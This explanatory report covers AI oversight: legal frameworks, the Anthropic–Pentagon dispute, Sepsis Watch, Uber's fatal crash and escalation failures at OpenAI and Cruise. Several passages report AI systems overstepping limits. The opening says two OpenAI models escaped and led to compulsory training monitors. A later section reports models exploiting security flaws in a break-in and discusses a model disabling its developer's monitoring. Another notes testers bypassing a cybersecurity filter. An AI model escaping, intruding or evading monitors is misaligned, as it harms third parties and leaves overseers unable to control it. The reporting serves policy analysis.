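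OpenAI has since made a new monitoring system compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two that escaped. The rule depends on a model's general capability, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has long-range autonomy. The system checks every token, the small unit of text that models read and write, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost.

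### When the operator is the military

SB 53 does little to help outsiders limit how the US government uses AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. A developer that wants to restrict military use has to rely on its contract, other laws or the design of the system.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to the security of its systems.

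An example shows how the three kinds of limit differ. Suppose an intelligence unit buys phone-location records for a million Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended two particular protests.

A contract could forbid mass surveillance of Americans on terms stricter than the law, and the supplier can negotiate the wording before anyone uses the system. But the lawyers may later disagree about whether drawing a list of 300 names from the records of a million people counts as "mass" surveillance. If the work is secret, the supplier may never learn about the list. If it does find out, it can complain, sue or end the contract, but the unit using the system will already have the names. The customer can also refuse the term at the start, as the government did.

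A contract could instead allow every lawful use and name the laws that apply. Military users would then work under rules that their own lawyers already interpret, and they would not need a supplier's permission for lawful operations. Elected legislators would also have more say over the limits than a company's executives. But from Anthropic's point of view, such a term adds no protection. The unit could make the list as long as the law lets it buy and analyse the records. The supplier would also be agreeing in advance that the limit changes whenever the law does.

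Technical safeguards work at the moment of use, without waiting for a court to act. The supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests, add software that blocks them, or keep the model on its own computers to see how customers use it. But somebody first has to define "mass surveillance" in terms that software can recognise. This is difficult because a file of phone locations may not show whose phones they are, and an analyst could divide the job into several ordinary-looking database queries.

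GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity filter gives some idea of how difficult this is. On deliberately hard examples, it caught about 89% of the responses it should have, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were correct catches, and the rest were false alarms. Outside testers also found ways around it, and the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that worked on many requests. A surveillance filter might do better or worse, since the subject is different and this test was designed to be hard. But a false alarm could harm a soldier who needs an answer during an operation far more than a programmer who can rephrase a question.

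The government argued that this kind of control, Anthropic's ability to influence its models, was itself a security risk. The concern has some merit, because a commander who depends on a system needs to know that its supplier won't alter it or switch it off in a crisis. But a supplier with no influence over its model has no means of its own to stop a forbidden use. Removing that influence would therefore also remove what would make a technical limit more reliable than a written promise.

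Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

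These cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that asks for limits. A victory for Anthropic would make it safer for companies to ask for limits, but it would neither require the Pentagon to accept them nor settle what "mass surveillance" means.

### Firmer procedures, looser safeguards

If a law punishes companies for breaking promises but lets them choose what to promise, a cautious lawyer may advise them to promise less. OpenAI's documents partly fit this prediction. Its official framework under SB 53 is now the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, and OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required.

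| Document | Safeguards against misalignment at the High cybersecurity level | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Required for large-scale internal deployment | Company policy, written before SB 53 became law |
| GPT-5.3-Codex system card, February 2026 | Required only if the model also has long-range autonomy | OpenAI's explanation of the policy |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No specific requirement; OpenAI applies "appropriate" measures | Official framework under SB 53 |

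The May document defines "Tier 2" in almost the same words as the High level, but attaches no particular safeguard to it. In a February article, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding under California law. By July, she was calling the framework voluntary. Anyone making the Midas Project's complaint about a new model would no longer find the disputed requirement in the document OpenAI has designated for this purpose.

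In other respects, the May document is stricter. The Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the May document uses SB 53's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI must reassess the document at least once a year and record its reasons for material changes. Legal force seems to have made the company's procedures firmer and widened the range of harms they cover, but the specific safeguards stayed in the voluntary document.

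Fear of liability is only one possible reason. OpenAI wanted a single document to satisfy both Californian and European law, and general wording makes that easier. According to TensorFeed, a website that covers AI companies, Anthropic also separated its documents, publishing a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, while Google DeepMind had no separate compliance document.

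Some of the loose wording is also older than SB 53. In April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy out of a category it formally tracked and made it a research subject, because it thought it did not yet understand the risk well enough. This helps explain why it had no threshold to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. The change was partly a retreat, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories and found the rules on misuse less confused than before.

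The definition of the highest level, "Critical", was also open to dispute, regardless of SB 53. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and Johnston both thought OpenAI's models appeared to have reached this level. But Johnston acknowledged that the flaws the models had used might not have been severe enough to meet the definition.

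The framework's instruction for a Critical model looks clearer. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. In August 2026, two weeks before Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the model might reach that level. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. In a policy statement that also discusses Astra's safeguards, OpenAI says it will "slow or stop" work on systems it can't sufficiently protect, "as required per our preparedness framework", but the framework does not mention slowing down. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt ends once it has specified the safeguards, but slowing its work before then does not meet the requirement.

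A legislature could avoid some of these arguments by writing specific safeguards into the law, and OpenAI has asked California to do this. The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the original bill, proposed that the law require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing.

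An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought the proposal might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford such monitoring, but he accepted that this protection might be necessary. Whatever OpenAI's motive, if the legislature wrote the duty to monitor, a company could not remove it by publishing a new framework.

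OpenAI's proposal also has a gap, because it would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's system would not meet this definition, even though the disputed row described that danger. OpenAI wants to cover it with separate security requirements, which legislators would also have to word.

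## What operators do with a safety requirement

A law, contract or company policy may require a person to oversee an AI system, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk uses. That person usually does the overseeing on top of an existing job. They have to watch a screen, decide whether what it shows is right, and either act or persuade a colleague to act. The people who write such requirements rarely do this work, and they may not know how long it takes or whether anyone can do it.

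### Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can make organs fail. About one in five patients admitted to Duke University Hospital in North Carolina develops it, and about one in ten of those dies during the stay, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). US regulators check whether hospitals complete one set of tests and treatments within three hours and another within six. In mid-2018, Duke's emergency department completed the three-hour set for only about half of its sepsis patients, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020).

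An earlier sepsis warning system had made little difference. It put pop-up messages in patients' electronic records, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. In 2016 a team of clinicians, statisticians and engineers began work on a replacement, Sepsis Watch. Every hour, its model uses a patient's history, vital signs, test results and medication to estimate the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. An app shows each emergency patient as a coloured card, red for high risk and black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.

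The team didn't want to send more alerts to busy emergency doctors, so it gave the app to the rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. When a red or black card appeared, the nurse had to phone the patient's emergency doctor. Only the doctor could diagnose sepsis. The team also worked with regulatory officials to make sure the software counted as decision support and not a diagnostic device, and leaving the diagnosis to a doctor presumably helped.

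The model's threshold for "high risk" depended partly on how many alerts the nurses could handle. Clinical leaders decided that one nurse could manage up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, the app flagged about 7 patients as high risk and 14 as meeting the criteria. A high-risk alert had a 20% chance of being right, so one or two of those seven patients would develop sepsis. The high-risk alerts may not have been much more accurate than the old pop-ups, although staff probably cancelled some correct pop-ups. The larger change was that a person now told doctors about an alert.

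Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018, after about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the work of students and trainees.

### The nurses' repair work

The nurse's official task was to make a phone call, but the call reversed the usual order of authority because a nurse who had never seen the patient was telling a senior doctor what might be wrong. The nurses and doctors worked in different parts of the hospital and hardly knew each other. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?", according to Hao (2023) in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*.

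*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, which began about four months after the launch. Early on, some doctors had asked the nurses who they were and whether the calls had to do with a lawsuit. These doctors worried that a patient they decided not to treat might turn out to have sepsis and sue for malpractice.

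The nurses found ways to make the calls easier to accept. They read the patient's full record before calling, so they could mention the cough that had brought him in or the antibiotics the doctor had already ordered. The designers had not planned for this step. The nurses also grouped patients from the same area into one call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

The anthropologist Elish (2018) observed and interviewed staff at Duke while the team was still developing the tool. In *Repairing Innovation*, she and Watkins later called the nurses' efforts repair work, the labour of mending the routines and relationships that a new system disrupts. They argue that organisations overlook this labour because they think of innovation as building the system, and that the people who make the system usable get little credit.

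Some of the repair work resulted from the team's engineering decision to put accuracy ahead of explanation. It did this partly because doctors treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause. That was a sensible reason when choosing a model, but doctors whose patients seemed well wanted to know why the app had flagged a risk of sepsis. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses had to look for reasons in the patient's record because the model didn't provide them.

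The model also used doctors' actions, such as ordering a blood culture, because this improved its predictions. One doctor complained of getting a call about an hour after every such order, when the doctor was already considering an infection. Information that made the model more accurate could therefore make the calls less useful, and an accuracy test would not reveal this.

The arrangement could also delay urgent care. Half of the emergency patients with sepsis met the criteria within two hours of arriving. Nurses who felt uneasy about calling with so little information sometimes waited for more results, and a doctor who was busy resuscitating someone might not answer for another hour or two. Involving two people also didn't always provide two opinions. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues about not arguing with doctors who weren't worried, because the doctors knew the patient and the nurse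 was looking at a screen. This may have been good judgement, but it made the nurse a weaker check on the doctor than you would expect from a diagram of the process.

In response, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call if a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. For unfinished treatment, they began to call the bedside nurse directly instead of a charge nurse who had to pass on the message. A committee of doctors, nurses, IT staff and managers met monthly to approve such changes. The developers followed the principle "we built it, we own it" and continued to monitor the model after launch.

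It is less clear how much all this helped patients. Hospital managers reported a dramatic improvement, but Hao describes the evidence as anecdotal. According to Royer's (2020) summary of their report, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls, by reminding doctors about sepsis, had helped more than the alerts themselves. People who had built the system did much of the other research, and four of the 15 clinicians in the interview study had helped develop it.

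Research on a different model gives some support to the idea that having a person pass on the warning matters. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced the model. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported that they had told a doctor about the concern, which happened in about 55% of cases. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the fall in deaths, and nurses may have been quicker to report the patients who looked most ill.

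Researchers have since tested the Sepsis Watch model on records from four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but a new hospital would still have to find out who should make the calls and when a doctor will listen.

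### Inspectors who helped to build their own tool

An obvious remedy is to have operators and developers build the system together. *Co-creation with machine learning* (van Krimpen and van der Voort, 2025) examines an attempt to do this at the Dutch Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate. As part of a programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, a small team of data scientists, inspectors and project managers built a tool that collects online advertisements for fluorinated gases and scores how likely each is to involve a violation. Inspectors labelled the advertisements used to train the model, and could then use the scores to decide which companies to investigate or visit.

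Van Krimpen spent time with the data scientists over a year and interviewed 15 people. He and van der Voort found that some boundaries between developers and inspectors had blurred. The two groups agreed on a goal, met in person and felt that they owned the result. One inspector said, "I think we really developed it together."

Other boundaries between the data scientists and the inspectors persisted. The data scientists constantly had to rephrase what they meant, and an inspector noticed that everyone except its makers called the product a "tool". One data scientist said that many inspectors saw data science as magic, while an inspector said that the data scientists had no idea what an inspection was like. The two groups met for the project but did not take part in each other's daily work. The inspectors also had less time for the project because they had to fit it around the inspections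 on which their managers assessed them, whereas innovation was part of the data scientists' job.

The project also created new boundaries, mainly among the inspectors. Those on the team had learned its language and were invested in its success, unlike their colleagues. Some had expected the tool to solve their problems, and one was disappointed that it didn't uncover companies they had never heard of. Van Krimpen and van der Voort call this a waterbed effect, because lowering one boundary raised another.

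Van Krimpen and van der Voort's findings do not fully fit Carlile's account of boundaries. He thought groups need a common vocabulary and shared meanings before they can resolve conflicting interests. In the Dutch project, people seemed to agree on a common interest while still misunderstanding each other's words. Van Krimpen and van der Voort acknowledge that the programme was designed to unite the groups around a goal, and that it tended to attract inspectors who already liked technology. The pressure on inspectors' time also suggests that the team had set aside its conflicting interests more than it had resolved them.

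Something similar may have happened at Duke, although nobody there used the term. The developers worked closely with the nurses, and the hardest boundary was then between the nurses and the emergency doctors, most of whom had not helped design the system. In both places, a few operators became good advocates for the tool, but the organisation still had to win over the other intended users.

### Hospital committees and missing nurses

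Guidance for hospitals often recommends putting all the relevant occupations on one committee. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published frameworks, recommends including data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethics and legal experts, and patients. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, suggests a committee with clinical, legal and IT leads, though the law itself does not require one.

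Researchers know much more about who should sit on these committees than about how their members settle disagreements. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that clinical AI governance has been discussed widely in theory but that real examples are rare. It describes its own example, in which staff monitor an AI agent built into patients' records, engineers fix problems, and experiments then measure whether the fixes worked.

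*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes another project, this one involving a hospital's lawyers as well as medical leaders, cybersecurity staff and frontline clinicians. The ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, so the hospital could use the software on its wards without a formal trial protocol. Use was optional, and the hospital intended clinical responsibilities to stay the same. This should reassure a lawyer who wants to know who is answerable for a decision. But a doctor who relies on the language model's text has to decide how carefully to check it, and checking is extra work.

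Nurses do much of this work but often have little part in the decisions. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* surveyed 36 US research sites, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part in decisions about generative AI at 94% of the sites. Nurses took part significantly less often than researchers and IT staff.

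In 2023, UC Davis Health in California tried out a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing in a bone marrow transplant unit. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that managers told nurses the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, knew that those measurements change late in such a stroke, after signs such as slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient, which the sensor could not detect. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

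Beebe was also a union representative, and her contract allowed her to request a formal discussion before the trial began. She felt managers treated her questions as resistance to technology. A committee seat would have given her another chance to ask those questions, but nobody would have had to answer them.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The nurses at Duke made an awkward design work by adding steps. In Uber's self-driving test programme, by contrast, engineers limited what the car would do in an emergency and relied on an operator to do the rest. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in November 2019.

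The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, then did nothing for one second. Engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently, and they expected the operator to deal with a real emergency in the meantime. They had also programmed the car to sound a warning and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard, if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision altogether. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human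 driver to react.

A rough calculation shows what the delay may have cost. The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 23 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum that Uber's software allowed, its speed on reaching her would have been:

√(19² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6 metres per second, or about 14 mph

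The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The calculation ignores the time brakes need to respond, so the impact speed would have been higher than calculated, but a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 20 mph than at 39. Uber's modified Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

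All this left the operator as the main safeguard. She was looking down for most of the last few seconds before the crash, and her personal phone was streaming a television programme. Uber prohibited operators from using phones while driving and had a camera pointed at them, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months earlier, the company had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. One person then had to watch the road for hours at a time while the car usually needed no help. People's attention tends to drift in such conditions, a problem known as automation complacency.

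The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was that the vehicle's operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

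### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator was closest to the failure but had little control over it, and blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed.

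The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. The operator had a brake pedal and might well have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. She had also broken a clear rule. But Uber decided how long the software would wait, how many people would sit in the car and how often anyone would check on them. The NTSB examined those decisions, but only the operator was punished in the criminal case.

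Less dramatic versions occur in hospitals. An intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Suppose a nurse gets 12 alerts in a shift and spends ten minutes on each. If half are false, the nurse spends an hour on false alarms. If another patient deteriorates during that hour, the records will include who was on duty but probably not why that nurse was elsewhere.

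### When a named person is a real safeguard

A named human overseer sometimes prevents harm, and removing that person can leave nobody answerable, though critics can make human oversight sound like a way to arrange a scapegoat. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people have meaningful control over an autonomous system only if, among other things, its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. On this view, naming someone who can't understand the system doesn't provide meaningful control, and the remedy is to appoint someone who can.

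When an AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure as a possible sepsis case, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids, the standard response. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He refused, even after the charge nurse insisted. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

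Hart could examine the patient, knew enough to recognise the danger and was willing to disobey. He was also lucky that a doctor was within earshot. The Duke nurses had the training but couldn't see the patient, and the operator in Tempe could have braked, but the job made it hard to stay alert. Naming the nurses or the operator as responsible would not have let the nurses see the patient or made it easier for the operator to stay alert.

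Making people responsible can also distort their judgement. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may give antibiotics to everyone the software flags, including the four in five high-risk patients who don't need them. Duke's researchers planned for this by including measures of overtreatment in their evaluation of Sepsis Watch. If a hospital recorded only missed cases, this overtreatment would look like good oversight.

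Some researchers now study oversight as a job in its own right. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a study in which 20 primary care doctors with supervisory experience reviewed messages that an AI system or human clinicians had drafted for patients. The doctors could edit each message or decide not to send it, and the researchers later asked seven of them how much effort the task took. An organisation could run a similar study before it writes "a doctor reviews every message" into a policy, and use the answers to decide how many messages one doctor can review.

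After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and removed the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, so the car could stop even if both people missed the danger.

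## Escalation and incident reports: how warnings change on the way up and out

When somebody notices a danger, another person usually has to decide what to do about it. Escalation means passing the case up to someone with authority to act, while an incident report is an account sent outside the organisation, to a regulator or the police. A nurse at Duke could pass on a warning in one phone call to one doctor. In a large technology company, investigators, lawyers, communications staff and executives may all handle a warning before anyone outside hears of it, and each of them may shorten it.

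In June 2025, OpenAI staff considered telling the police about a ChatGPT user but decided against it, and eight months later she killed eight people. In October 2023, more than 100 employees of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, learned that one of its cars had dragged a woman along a street, but colleagues who briefed two of the company's main regulators the same morning did not mention it.

### The account that OpenAI banned

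Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and then killed herself. Six died at the local secondary school. The other two were her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's earlier decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen staff looked at the posts. They banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning".

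Only Van Rootselaar learned from the ban that she had broken OpenAI's rules, so the police could not compare her posts with anything they might already have known about her. *Our commitment to community safety* explains that most of OpenAI's enforcement, including bans for violence, likewise takes place between the company and the user.

The ban also made it harder for OpenAI to notice if she became more dangerous. She opened a second account, which the company's system for catching returning users missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Banning her settled whether she could use ChatGPT, but what mattered in Tumbler Ridge was whether she was dangerous.

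### What "imminent and credible" meant in practice

OpenAI's standard for contacting the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). O'Leary's letter suggests that staff had applied this standard more narrowly than its wording implies. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing its target, means and timing. The change would make little sense unless the absence of such details had previously counted against a referral. O'Leary did not say whether reviewers had required all three details or had only given them a lot of weight.

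Those details are a proxy for danger. Reviewers can check for them quickly and defend the result, but they may refer the wrong people. Suppose one user writes, as a bad joke, that he will shoot his manager at the depot on Friday with his brother's rifle. Another spends three weeks describing school shootings in which she is the killer, without ever naming a school or a date. A reviewer looking for a target, means and timing would refer only the first user, but a reviewer who asked which of them was more worrying might refer only the second.

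O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. Yet the published standard has hardly changed. OpenAI still promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Someone who compared only the old and new wording would not guess that OpenAI would now refer the same account.

OpenAI may have relaxed the criteria before the shooting, which is also awkward for the company. O'Leary dated its work on them with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to "several months" before her letter. She described what would happen if staff discovered the account today, but did not mention anyone rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria were in use by the end of 2025, a search of that year's bans for violence might have found this account in time.

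### The privacy argument for a high threshold

After the shooting, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to change its practice. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued that the government should instead require AI companies to be more open and apply consistent standards. He warned that making companies report more users to the police could undermine privacy.

The strength of this argument depends on how many harmless people a looser rule would catch. As an invented example, suppose that OpenAI's staff review 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that five of those users will go on to attack someone. Staff would refer 100 accounts under a strict rule, including two of the five, and 2,000 under a looser rule, including four of the five.

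The police now have a chance to prevent two more attacks, but they also have to look into 1,996 people who were never going to hurt anyone, up from 98. Only one referral in 500 concerns a real attacker, compared with one in 50 under the strict rule, so officers may begin to treat referrals as routine. Some of the 1,996 will be writing thrillers, and others will be in a mental health crisis that a visit from an armed officer could make worse. People who hear of such visits may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to a helpline.

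These are good reasons not to report everyone an automated system flags. They are weaker in the case of Van Rootselaar's account, because staff had already read her posts and judged them serious enough for a ban. A company reading one person's chats may also be unable to find out whether she owns a gun or has threatened anybody before, whereas the police can often check. If the company waits until a user reveals her means and timing, it is waiting for evidence that the police may be better placed to find.

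Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Outsiders know how this case ended, but not how many similar accounts the same reviewers saw that year, or how many of those users did nothing. The openness Geist calls for would help. If OpenAI published how many accounts it bans for violence, how many it refers to the police and what the police find, people could debate the threshold using real figures.

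### Who made the decision

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, meaning that the claimant believes this but does not know it first-hand.

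Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. The statements Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

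If OpenAI's account is right, the reviewers applied too narrow a rule, and a better one might have changed the result. If the lawsuits are right, the investigators thought the case met the standard but lost to people with more authority, much as ethics staff at other companies have described losing to product managers. In that case, rewriting the criteria would do little good unless the investigators could also insist on a referral.

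More evidence may soon be available. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in September, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). A US federal judge has since ordered the release of the records with most redactions removed (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*). The chats should show what information the reviewers had, but the claimants will need OpenAI's internal messages to find out who recommended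 what.

### The collision in San Francisco

The Cruise case left a much fuller record. In January 2024, Cruise released a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM) (Cruise, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview any of the regulators.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped briefly, then moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

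Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise also hired, found that the car moved a second time because its software had misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect little of the woman except one raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side collision. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. The car was already in the outside lane, but the software did not treat the lane as a place to stop because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map.

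Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. So Cruise could truthfully blame the Nissan for the first impact, but not for the dragging.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

A contractor at the scene saw blood and pieces of skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photographs and videos. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees later opened the database, but Quinn Emanuel could not establish whether any of them had viewed the pictures.

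Cruise ran most of its response through a video call and a chat channel that it called the "War Room". About 20 people took part at first, and the company then paged up to 200 more. They were supposed to work out what had happened, but they soon concentrated on the news coverage. Early reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved these reports wrong, and its executives were desperate to get this across. One vice president wrote that they were "under siege".

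The car had also recorded a 45-second video of the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until the rest of the car's data had uploaded, at 6:28. By then Matt Wood, an engineer and the director of systems integrity, had worked out what happened without the video, using data from the centre that assists the cars remotely. At 3:45 a.m. he told the 77 people then in the chat channel that the car had moved one or two car lengths, apparently with the woman underneath.

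Wood's warning was an engineer's inference, and it reached the company's top leaders in less than three hours. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where it was discussed. At 6:25 the chief operating officer sent a message about it to six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the leadership team discussed it at 6:45.

The leaders then considered correcting what Cruise had told the public but decided against it because, as one participant recalled, they thought editing the statement would hurt the company's credibility. Communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after hitting the woman. The staff who drafted that line during the night had not known it was wrong, but by then senior members of the team did. Cruise deleted the line ten days later, after a lawyer objected.

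Around midday, engineers showed the leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the problem. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineer's term for a very rare situation.

### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise spoke to five sets of officials on 3 October. Its staff planned to give a short summary, play the full video and wait for questions. Several employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself".

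| Officials | What Cruise did | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection | An adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator | Tried to play the full video, which kept freezing | Nothing in the meeting; Cruise sent the file that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably played the full video, with glitches | Nothing, according to the DMV, which believes the video ended at the first stop |
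| California Public Utilities Commission | Phoned an analyst; the caller says he offered to show the video, and she says he did not | Nothing |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Played the full video several times without problems | Officials saw the movement, asked about it and got answers |

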